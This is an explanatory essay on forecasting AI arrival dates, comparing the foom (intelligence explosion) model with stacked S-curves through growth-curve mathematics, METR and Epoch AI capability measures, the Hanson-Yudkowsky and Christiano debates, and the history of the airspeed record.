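# Foom and stacked sigmoids: two models of AI progress and what they imply for arrival dates

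## Growth curves, thresholds and arrival dates

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually give a date, such as the year in which AI systems will do a month of programming unaided or take over AI research from people. Any such date depends on an assumption about the shape of progress between now and then. Two models of that shape, foom and stacked sigmoids, can give very different dates from the same starting point.

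Foom is a very fast rise in AI ability, driven by AI improving AI, within days to a few years of some trigger. The idea took hold around the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an essay published by MIRI (2007), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Smarter minds design still smarter minds, and each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, on average. Physical limits eventually stop the process, but only after it has produced minds far more powerful than human ones, on this view.

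A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. In the stacked sigmoid model, each technology or method follows one such curve, and a new one starts to climb as an older one flattens. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example. Propeller planes improved until they reached their limits, then jets replaced them and did the same. The last technology, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, so the record still stands.

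Predicted arrival dates depend on which model is right. If foom is right, extending the past trend will put the later milestones too late, perhaps by decades. If progress comes in stacked sigmoids, the date depends on whether the current S-curve levels off above or below the milestone and, if below, on how long the next one takes to start. A simpler view, which Yudkowsky associated with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, lies between the two. In this view, technology follows smooth exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when it will pass a given point. Foom and stacked sigmoids are easiest to understand as departures from that exponential.

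### Four growth curves

In the table, *x* is the quantity that grows and *t* is time. The other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Time to double from *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *x* = *x*₀ + *bt* | *x*/*b*, so longer each time |
| Exponential | *x* = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*T*) | always *T* |
| Hyperbolic | *x* = *K*/(*s* − *t*) | half the time left before date *s* |
| Logistic | *x* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))) | about 0.69/*k* at first, then longer; no doubling from *L*/2 upward |

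Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. A tap that runs at ten litres a minute takes one minute to double the water in a bath from 10 to 20 litres, but eight minutes to double it from 80 to 160.

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the standard example of bacteria, which double every few hours when they have warmth and unlimited food.

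Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. The hyperbolic curve is the extreme case, because its formula reaches infinity at a finite date (*s* in the table). Ten years before *s*, the next doubling takes five years, the one after it takes two and a half years, and the third takes fifteen months.

Human population followed a curve of this kind for a long time. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a slightly more general hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and the estimates deviated from it by only about 7%. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population copes better with its environment and so grows faster per head. The fitted curve reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and they named Friday 13 November as the date. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs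 (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice was a joke.

That day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive, whereas the 1960 formula gives 179 billion for one year before the blow-up. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that the population growth rate had already peaked around 1970, and they treat the infinity in such a formula as the sign of a coming change of regime. It seems sensible to treat an infinity in a model of AI progress the same way. A hyperbola can fit centuries of data and still fail well before its final date.

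The logistic curve is the usual sigmoid. It starts like an exponential, but its relative growth rate falls linearly toward zero as *x* approaches the ceiling *L*, which it never reaches. Von Foerster and colleagues cite the example of fruit flies in a milk bottle, which multiply freely until they crowd each other. At a tenth of the ceiling, the next doubling takes only 17% longer than the earliest doublings, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. At a quarter of the ceiling, it takes 58% longer. The curve stops steepening at its inflection point, which is half the ceiling, and from there *x* can never double again.

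### Logarithmic axes

Most charts of AI progress have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, as they would on an ordinary axis. The steps from 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8 are therefore all the same height. An exponential doubles in every period *T*, so it climbs by the same height each period and appears as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

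On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line, linear growth gradually flattens, hyperbolic growth curves upward until it is vertical, and logistic growth looks straight for a while and then levels off. Plotting data on this axis is therefore a quick test for exponential growth, but a rough one, because scatter in the data can obscure a shallow bend.

One way to test for hyperbolic growth is to plot one divided by the quantity, which falls to zero in a straight line if the growth is hyperbolic. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) includes such a plot for world population. From 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. But the population growth rate had peaked three decades before 2000, so someone looking at the plot can miss a real change in the trend for a long time.

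### Measure, threshold and curve

A forecaster needs a capability measure, a threshold and a curve to predict an arrival date. The capability measure is a number that represents how capable AI systems are. The threshold is the value at which a given milestone counts as reached. The curve projects the measure forward from today, and the arrival date is when the curve crosses the threshold.

Two capability measures dominate the current argument. One is the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock, the AI attempts the same tasks six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve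 to the AI's chance of success as tasks get longer. Where that curve passes 50%, METR reads off the horizon. (This logistic runs over task length, so it has no bearing on whether progress over the years is sigmoid.)

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can do anything a person can do in two hours. It also does not mean that the AI works for two hours. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to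 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into a single number. Epoch AI assumes that a model of capability *C* gets an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D* and steepness *a*, and estimates *C*, *D* and *a* together from all the results. *C* is the model's ECI. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

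The main reason to build such an index is that it has no maximum. A score capped at 100% cannot show exponential growth, because a model that scores 60% cannot double its score. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. A model at 145 should score 48%, and one at 150 should score 72%. At 155, 160 and 165, the expected scores are 88%, 96% and 98%. The score follows a sigmoid even though capability rises steadily, so anyone who looked only at the score would think progress had stalled. Epoch AI says individual benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years.

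The apparent shape of progress also depends on the measure. Epoch AI notes that five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI was launched. With that conversion, a gain of ten points a year is a straight line in ECI and an exponential with a six-month doubling time in time horizon. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts show the same progress on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. The equal spacing of ECI points comes from Epoch AI's choice of the logistic formula. The time horizon's spacing is uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

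So whether AI progress is exponential depends on how progress is measured. Switching to a different measure doesn't change the forecast arrival date, as long as the forecaster converts both the curve and the threshold.

If growth is exponential, the time to reach a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. Suppose the time horizon is ten hours today and doubles every six months, and the threshold is 160 hours, about a working month. Reaching it takes four doublings, so the arrival date is two years away.

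The calculation depends on how well the measure matches the milestone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with those from real research work inside OpenAI, both at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long. If the milestone concerns real research work, that factor adds five doublings, or two and a half years at the same pace.

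### When it arrives and how fast it goes afterwards

When a milestone arrives is a separate question from how fast progress goes after it. Astral Codex Ten has also covered a forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. This forecast is only about speed, so it could be right whether the three years begin in 2027 or in 2060.

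Foom is primarily a claim about speed, namely that once AI can improve AI well enough, later milestones follow in quick succession. That point could still be far off, so a person can believe in foom and expect it late. Under stacked sigmoids, a milestone may arrive early if the current sigmoid rises high enough to reach it, but progress may then stay flat for a long time.

### Dates as probabilities

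Nobody knows which curve is right, so a careful forecast is a probability distribution over dates, described by percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 10% chance of having arrived. The chance is 50% by the median and 90% by the 90th percentile.

Suppose a forecaster's 10th percentile for a milestone's arrival is 2029, the median 2033 and the 90th percentile 2055. The 10th percentile is four years before the median, and the 90th is 22 years after it, so the distribution is right-skewed. Forecasts of arrival dates tend to have this shape because a future milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive any number of years from now. It may also never arrive, and a forecaster who gives that a 15% chance has no 90th percentile date because the probability of arrival never exceeds 85%.

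Forecasts of the capability measure itself can skew in the same way. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The 80th percentile is 16 hours above the median and the 20th is only 9 below, but each differs from the median by a factor of about 1.6, so the skew almost disappears on a logarithmic axis. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

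A shift in the median arrival date can sound more drastic than it is. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports corrections, made after outside criticism, to one of the forecasting models for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. With the corrections, the median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of its arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, which is still a large chance for anyone who has to prepare for it.

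### Three curves with the same past

In the earlier example, the time horizon is ten hours and the threshold is 160 hours. If the horizon has doubled every six months for the past two and a half years, we can draw three curves that share this past. On the first, AI begins to speed up AI research today. The next doubling takes six months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and the horizon crosses the threshold in a little over eleven months. On the second, the horizon keeps doubling every six months and crosses the threshold in two years.

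The third curve is a logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours. It stays within about 3% of the exponential over the whole two and a half years, but it never crosses the threshold unless a new wave starts and lifts the measure past the old ceiling. Astral Codex Ten draws the same contrast between an exponential and a sigmoid, with a line marked "High" as the threshold.

In six months the three curves will be at 20 hours, 20 hours and a little under 19 hours. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval Cotra quotes for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, is 5.3 to 66 hours.

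## The foom hypothesis

The argument for foom predates the word. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its usual form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

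This reasoning implies a series of better and better machines, but not how fast they improve. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover both this case, in which the gains fizzle, and the case in which they explode. An argument for foom therefore needs further premises about how large the gains are and how long each one takes.

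### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the theory of machine learning since the 1950s, supplied rates. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts the clock when AI has about the same capacity as the whole community of computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of that community, counting both people and machines, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Then

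d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

In the first equation, *R* is the yearly spending on AI researchers. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, the pace of hardware progress is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years with the human community alone, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17.

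The two equations combine into one:

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Once *c* is large, the *c*² term dominates, and each doubling of the community takes half as long as the one before. This is hyperbolic growth, so *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.6 years for *R* = 1, 11.1 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred therefore makes the time to infinity less than five times as long.

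Solomonoff's main case was *R* = 0.1, or ten million dollars a year at the hardware prices he projected for about 2025. In the equation's solution, most of the growth comes near the end. The community takes a little over five years to double and another four and a half to reach ten times its original size. It then grows from ten times to a hundred times its original size in about one year and becomes infinite six weeks later.

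Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He did think hundredfold growth in 11 years was very likely. He thought the weak spot was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered.

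### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) has a simpler version of the same feedback, in a passage that Hanson (1998) quotes in *Singularity*. Computer performance doubles every couple of years because researchers find ways to make computers faster. If computers with human-level ability did the research, they would spend two years doubling the speed of computers and would then run twice as fast themselves. Their next two years of work would take one calendar year, and the two after that would take six months. In the essay's words, "Six months later, the computing power goes to infinity." A later version of the essay, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, extends the series to three months and 1.5 months.

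The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the essay, the AIs finish each doubling before they move to the faster hardware. If they moved to better chips continuously, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 2.9 years.

Robin Hanson, an economist who argued with Yudkowsky about this for decades, had already objected on a mailing list that the difficulty of increasing intelligence might grow faster than the researchers' own intelligence. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that recursive Moore's Law, meaning regular hardware doublings that speed up the AIs doing the research, could outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. This is wrong in general because it assumes that every doubling takes two years of work, as the AIs experience time. The table shows what happens if each doubling needs more work than the one before it.

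| Extra work needed for each new doubling | Calendar years for the first three doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 50% | 2, 1.5, 1.13 | 8 years |
| 90% | 2, 1.9, 1.81 | 40 years |
| 100% | 2, 2, 2 | never (exponential growth) |
| 150% | 2, 2.5, 3.13 | never (growth slows down) |

If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, the faster researchers only just keep up, and growth is an ordinary exponential. If the work more than doubles, progress slows, even though AIs do all the research and keep getting faster.

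Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for the fixed two years of work. Two years later, Hanson pointed out that hardware progress had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it over the previous half century. No one would expect its pace to double if the number of researchers doubled next year, either. This objection also applies to Solomonoff's second equation.

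Yudkowsky (1998) called the passage an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario, partly because nothing justified an endless run of doublings. He still considered it a minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in the quality of thought. Hanson did not accept it as a minimum, because he thought it might be far too optimistic in other respects.

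### The 2008 argument about speed

The fullest version of the argument is in a series of blog posts from late 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In it, Yudkowsky predicts a fast, local increase in AI capability, meaning one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades and happens within one project. The claim that the increase would be local needs separate premises from the claim that it would be fast.

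The argument about speed begins with cascades, in which one improvement opens the way to others. Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lines split just a few million years ago, but only humans build cities. He guessed that better modelling of other minds had led to better modelling of one's own, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded still more intelligence. Evolution worked at roughly the same slow pace throughout, so he saw no sign that better minds had become steeply harder to make.

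Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which let people save and share what they learned. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees' brains can't support this, so a modest change in brain design was still behind the difference. Even if he is right, this single case shows only that a cascade can happen in the design of minds, not how often cascades happen or how long they last.

A cycle is a cascade that feeds back into its own starting point. Yudkowsky compared such a cycle to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction in such a pile grows or dies away depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of fissions that each fission causes. When the team pulled out the control rod, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled about every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have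 died away.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements in AI. If each improvement leads to 0.9 more on average, one initial improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, before the process ends. At 0.99, the total is a hundred. At 1.1, the total grows without limit, and the hundredth round alone brings almost 14,000 improvements.

Hanson had already objected to cycles with the example of an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving each other. UberTool plans to improve them repeatedly in secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate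 of the world economy.

He also cited a real example, Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team to do this, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in what was probably the century's best technology for this purpose. But its tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

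Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. The tools helped the team type, draw and find documents, but they could not redesign the brains that still did most of the work. If tools took over a tenth of a team's work, even doing it instantly would make the team only 11% faster.

Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for a loop that includes the thinking itself, as when an AI redesigns the procedures it thinks with. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post, he used the chipmaker Intel to show the difference. If Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, he thought, their progress would not fall anywhere near its 1998 level, because their work depends more on their brains than on their computers. But if the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips, every improvement in the chips would speed up all of their thinking.

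Yudkowsky's reply explains why Engelbart's team did not take off, but it doesn't show that an AI would. An AI that redesigns its own thinking may still have to wait for experiments to run or for factories to make chips, and those delays would limit it just as human brains limited Engelbart's team.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what improvements consist of. Yudkowsky stressed insight, by which he meant a piece of knowledge that makes many other problems easier to solve. A few deep insights into how thinking works could therefore achieve more than years of routine engineering. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern tools demonstrated.

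Later developments in AI partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is a fairly simple idea that turned out to help with text, images, sound and much else, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But turning it into today's systems took enormous amounts of computing power and data and many small engineering improvements, which is closer to what Hanson described.

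The argument about speed ends with the claim that moderate growth would require a coincidence. An AI that improves itself feeds its output back into the process that produced it. Yudkowsky argued that such a loop should either peter out quickly or explode, and that returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to pass through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". In the reactor example, a hundred rounds at *k* = 0.95 reduce the rate to almost nothing, while the same number at 1.05 multiply it by about 130. To keep the rate within a factor of three of its starting value over those hundred rounds, *k* has to average between about 0.99 and 1.01.

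Hanson found this unpersuasive. In a real economy, he wrote, dozens of factors speed each other up, and growth is still usually exponential. Anyone can build a model that predicts infinite growth by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out everything that slows them down. He guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI goes from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, would need something like sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours.

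Yudkowsky replied that all of Hanson's examples relied on human brains, which had stayed the same. That is true, so the economic record can't rule out foom. It doesn't show, however, that an outcome between fizzling out and foom is unlikely. A fixed *k* allows only those two outcomes, but *k* can change. It may start well above 1 while easy improvements remain and fall below 1 as they run out, in which case AI improves very quickly for a while and then levels off. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the problem as a question about the returns on reinvested cognitive work, which forecasters now often express with the returns parameter *r*.

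### One project or many

Rapid self-improvement could benefit a whole industry at once if companies sell, copy or steal each other's advances. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the rest, a conclusion that requires premises beyond rapid self-improvement itself.

Under the foom hypothesis, a small lead can turn into a huge one. If one project's AI has a multiplication factor just above 1 and its nearest rival's is just below, the two may look almost equal on the day the leader crosses 1 but very different a month later. Rivals would also be unable to use each other's improvements, because AIs with different designs could not simply exchange parts of their minds. Yudkowsky also expected secrecy, because AI projects with different values would have less reason to cooperate than Engelbart and his fellow scientists, with whom he could share the mouse.

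Hanson answered with a list of conditions that affect the gap between competitors. It widens when past wins help a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, when firms share standards and when they need each other's products. He thought information had become much leakier over history. In his view, this was why farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, when one form seems to have wiped out all the others. He also expected AIs that worked well with other AIs to beat those that didn't. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would build up a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

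The two met for a live debate in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. So the debate was about locality, and both speakers more or less took a fast transition for granted. Hanson himself thought the world economy might one day double in weeks or months, based on earlier jumps in its growth rate. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson noted that the vote was little evidence of who was right.

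It left him with a narrower question about how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If there are a few big ones, a single team could find one, use it to find the next and get far ahead of the others, but if there are many small ones, no team can find enough of them alone. Even if companies keep pace with each other while people still do most of the research, that doesn't settle the question, because the runaway lead Yudkowsky describes would begin only once AI does the research.

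### The exchange with Christiano

Yudkowsky's later opponent, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, accepted much more of the argument. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he agreed that AI would speed up AI research and that growth would become extremely fast, but he expected growth to reach that speed continuously. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at self-improvement, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already be valuable enough to change the world.

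He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's takeoff of weeks or hours. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky objected early on to the suggestion that a slow takeoff means an earlier impact from AI. He said the impact comes earlier relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the impact at a later date. The names "fast" and "slow" make it easy to confuse the order of events with their calendar dates.

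Yudkowsky maintained that some abilities appear only past a threshold. Humans developed space programmes, for example, although chimpanzees had never had even a basic one. He also doubted that there would be much warning in the economy, because regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep early AI from transforming industries such as housing and medicine. World output might then never double over four years before the world ended. Christiano thought that smaller, profitable steps would come before any big jump, and that somebody would take them because so many people were spending so much money looking for improvements.

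By this time Yudkowsky had conceded part of his argument about the mechanism. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had improved very quickly without redesigning itself. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He counted this against Hanson, because it showed that a fairly simple design could jump ahead. But the 2008 argument had relied on recursion to explain fast progress, and AlphaGo had progressed quickly without it.

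Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet, since Yudkowsky's model implies little about what happens before the threshold. They did differ on how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky, favouring him by a factor of about two. But the medal, like AlphaGo, reflects how fast AI improved while people still ran the research, and doesn't test what happens once AI takes it over.

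### The missing start date

In August 2001, a reader of *Staring into the Singularity* calculated when computer speed would become infinite if each doubling took half as long as the one before. Assuming a doubling time of 18 months as of March 2001, the reader arrived at March 2004, three years later.

Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the series was a metaphor rather than a projection, and that it would start only once there were AI researchers with human-level ability. Until then, computing speed would keep doubling every 18 months. After that, he expected the curve to go vertical in a couple of weeks, because software would improve as well as hardware.

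The premises about cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and a single project describe what happens after a trigger, and none of them includes a date. To get an arrival date, a forecaster has to estimate when the trigger will come and add the length of the transition that follows.

Solomonoff estimated the length of the passage separately from the wait before it. He put the passage at 11 years, but it could not begin until somebody worked out a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years. Adding up all his stages puts the final milestone between 2022 and 2076, and nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how long the theory would take.

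Yudkowsky's start dates also varied. The version of his essay that Hanson quoted in 1998 had computers reaching human equivalence around 2035, while the version that Papworth quoted gave 2021, with the same series of halving times. In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that he could build an AI with greater than human abilities within five years, given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a human brain. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. The five-year estimate came from his opinion of his own programming plans, and nothing in the theory of feedback supports it.

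The Singularity Institute later said that it did not know when the intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster hardware would not solve it. People cannot predict when such insights will come by extending a chart, as they can with the price of computing. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law.

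Forecasters now have more evidence because they can watch AI take over parts of AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Suppose this is the trigger and the chance is exactly 60%. If self-improvement then leads to superintelligence in a couple of weeks, there is a 60% chance of superintelligence by early 2029. If it takes four years, as in the 1996 essay, the date moves to the end of 2032, and with Solomonoff's 11 years it moves to the end of 2039.

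Someone who agrees with Clark about the trigger but thinks self-improvement is as likely to fade as to explode would put the chance of foom by early 2029 at 30%.

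## The stacked sigmoid model

Solomonoff's worry about his own equations was that computing had kept getting cheaper only because new technologies kept arriving. In the stacked sigmoid model, the main things to forecast are when new technologies will arrive and how far each can take progress before it levels off.

### S-curves in the study of technology

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized S-curves among managers with his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into it. At first, much of the effort goes into learning and failed experiments, and performance hardly improves. Then engineers find out what works, and performance climbs steeply. As the technology approaches a physical limit, further effort achieves less and less. Foster thought that established firms often failed because they kept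 working on the old curve after a rival had started on a new one.

Forecasting an arrival date requires plotting performance against time rather than effort, and the curve keeps its shape only if effort comes at a steady rate. If spending doubles every year, each year brings about as much effort as all the earlier years together, so a technology can move quickly from the steep part of its curve to the flat part. If spending stops, performance levels off even if it is far from the physical limit.

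Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School checked the S-curve against the history of the disk drive industry in two papers in 1992. The first covered components, such as the heads that read and write data. Some firms got far more out of an old component than competitors who had decided it was near its limit, so the competitors' curves had flattened partly because those firms had stopped trying to improve it. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992) covered architecture, meaning new ways of putting components together, such as in a smaller drive. Newcomers had an advantage over established firms in architecture but not in components.

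Christensen also thought the usual drawing of one S-curve crossing another was misleading for a new architecture, because the new disk drives began in a different market. The first 5.25-inch drives held less than 8-inch ones, so minicomputer makers had little use for them, but desktop computer makers wanted small drives. So an apparent ceiling may only reflect what a firm believes, and the next wave may look worse than the old one on the measure people are watching.

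A larger test, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), compared several models on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 yearly observations. In the paper's own model, Step And Wait, performance jumps, stays level for a while and jumps again, and the size of the jumps and the length of the waits vary. This model predicted better than standard S-curves such as the Bass and Gompertz models. Moore's Law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. These results count against the logistic as a description of a single technology, but they fit the idea that progress comes in separate advances with waits between them.

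### The airspeed record

Aviation has a complete stack, from the first wave to the last. In 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt set a record of 755 km/h. The propeller was already close to its ceiling, because blade tips lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. Fifty years later, a heavily modified racer called Rare Bear set a piston-engine record of 850 km/h, only 13% faster.

Jets took the overall speed record in 1945, at 976 km/h, and by 1962 a Soviet jet had raised it to 2,681 km/h. Lockheed's SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, a record that has stood for fifty years. Astral Codex Ten calls this last generation of technology the ramjet, an engine that uses the plane's own speed to compress the air. The SR-71 actually had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed.

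The airspeed record rose by a factor of about 3.6 between the propeller record of 1939 and the jet record of 1962, or 5.6% a year. It rose by a factor of only 1.3 from 1962 to 1976, or 2% a year, and has not risen since.

The airspeed record stopped rising before it reached a physical limit. In 1967 the X-15, a crewed rocket plane, flew at about 7,270 km/h, nine years before the last record in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. The flight didn't count because a bomber had carried the X-15 into the air, and the records cover only crewed aircraft that can take off under their own power. The X-15 was much faster than the last record holder, but nobody paid to turn its technology into a plane that could use a runway. An engineer who knew only the physics would have expected the record to keep rising.

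The waves are also hard to find from the speeds alone, without knowing the engines. AI Impacts calculated that the record grew by about 26 km/h a year until just before 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at the old rate. From then until 1965 the record grew by about 208 km/h a year. But jets had held the record since 1945, and for their first ten years they barely changed the trend. Anyone who had only the speeds would put the start of the new wave eleven years too late.

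### The envelope

Suppose each wave has a ceiling *R* times as high as the last and follows it after *T* years. If the first ceiling is *L*, the later ones are *LR*, *LR*² and *LR*³, and they come after *T*, 2*T* and 3*T* years. By year *t* there have been *t*/*T* further waves, so the envelope is

*E*(*t*) = *L* · *R*^(*t*/*T*) = *L* · e^((ln *R*/*T*)*t*)

The envelope grows exponentially at a rate of ln(*R*)/*T* and doubles every *T* · ln 2/ln *R*. With *R* = 10 and *T* = 3 years, the growth rate is 0.77 a year and the doubling time is about 11 months. Squaring *R* has the same effect as halving *T*. The doubling time is about five and a half months whether the ceiling rises a hundredfold every three years or tenfold every 18 months.

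The formula only connects the ceilings. The actual path between them is the sum of the logistic curves. If each wave takes two years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, the total grows by a factor of about 1.6 in the slowest year of each cycle and about 3 in the fastest. A hundredfold gain takes six years, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the slowest year would predict almost ten, and one who extrapolated from the fastest would predict just over four.

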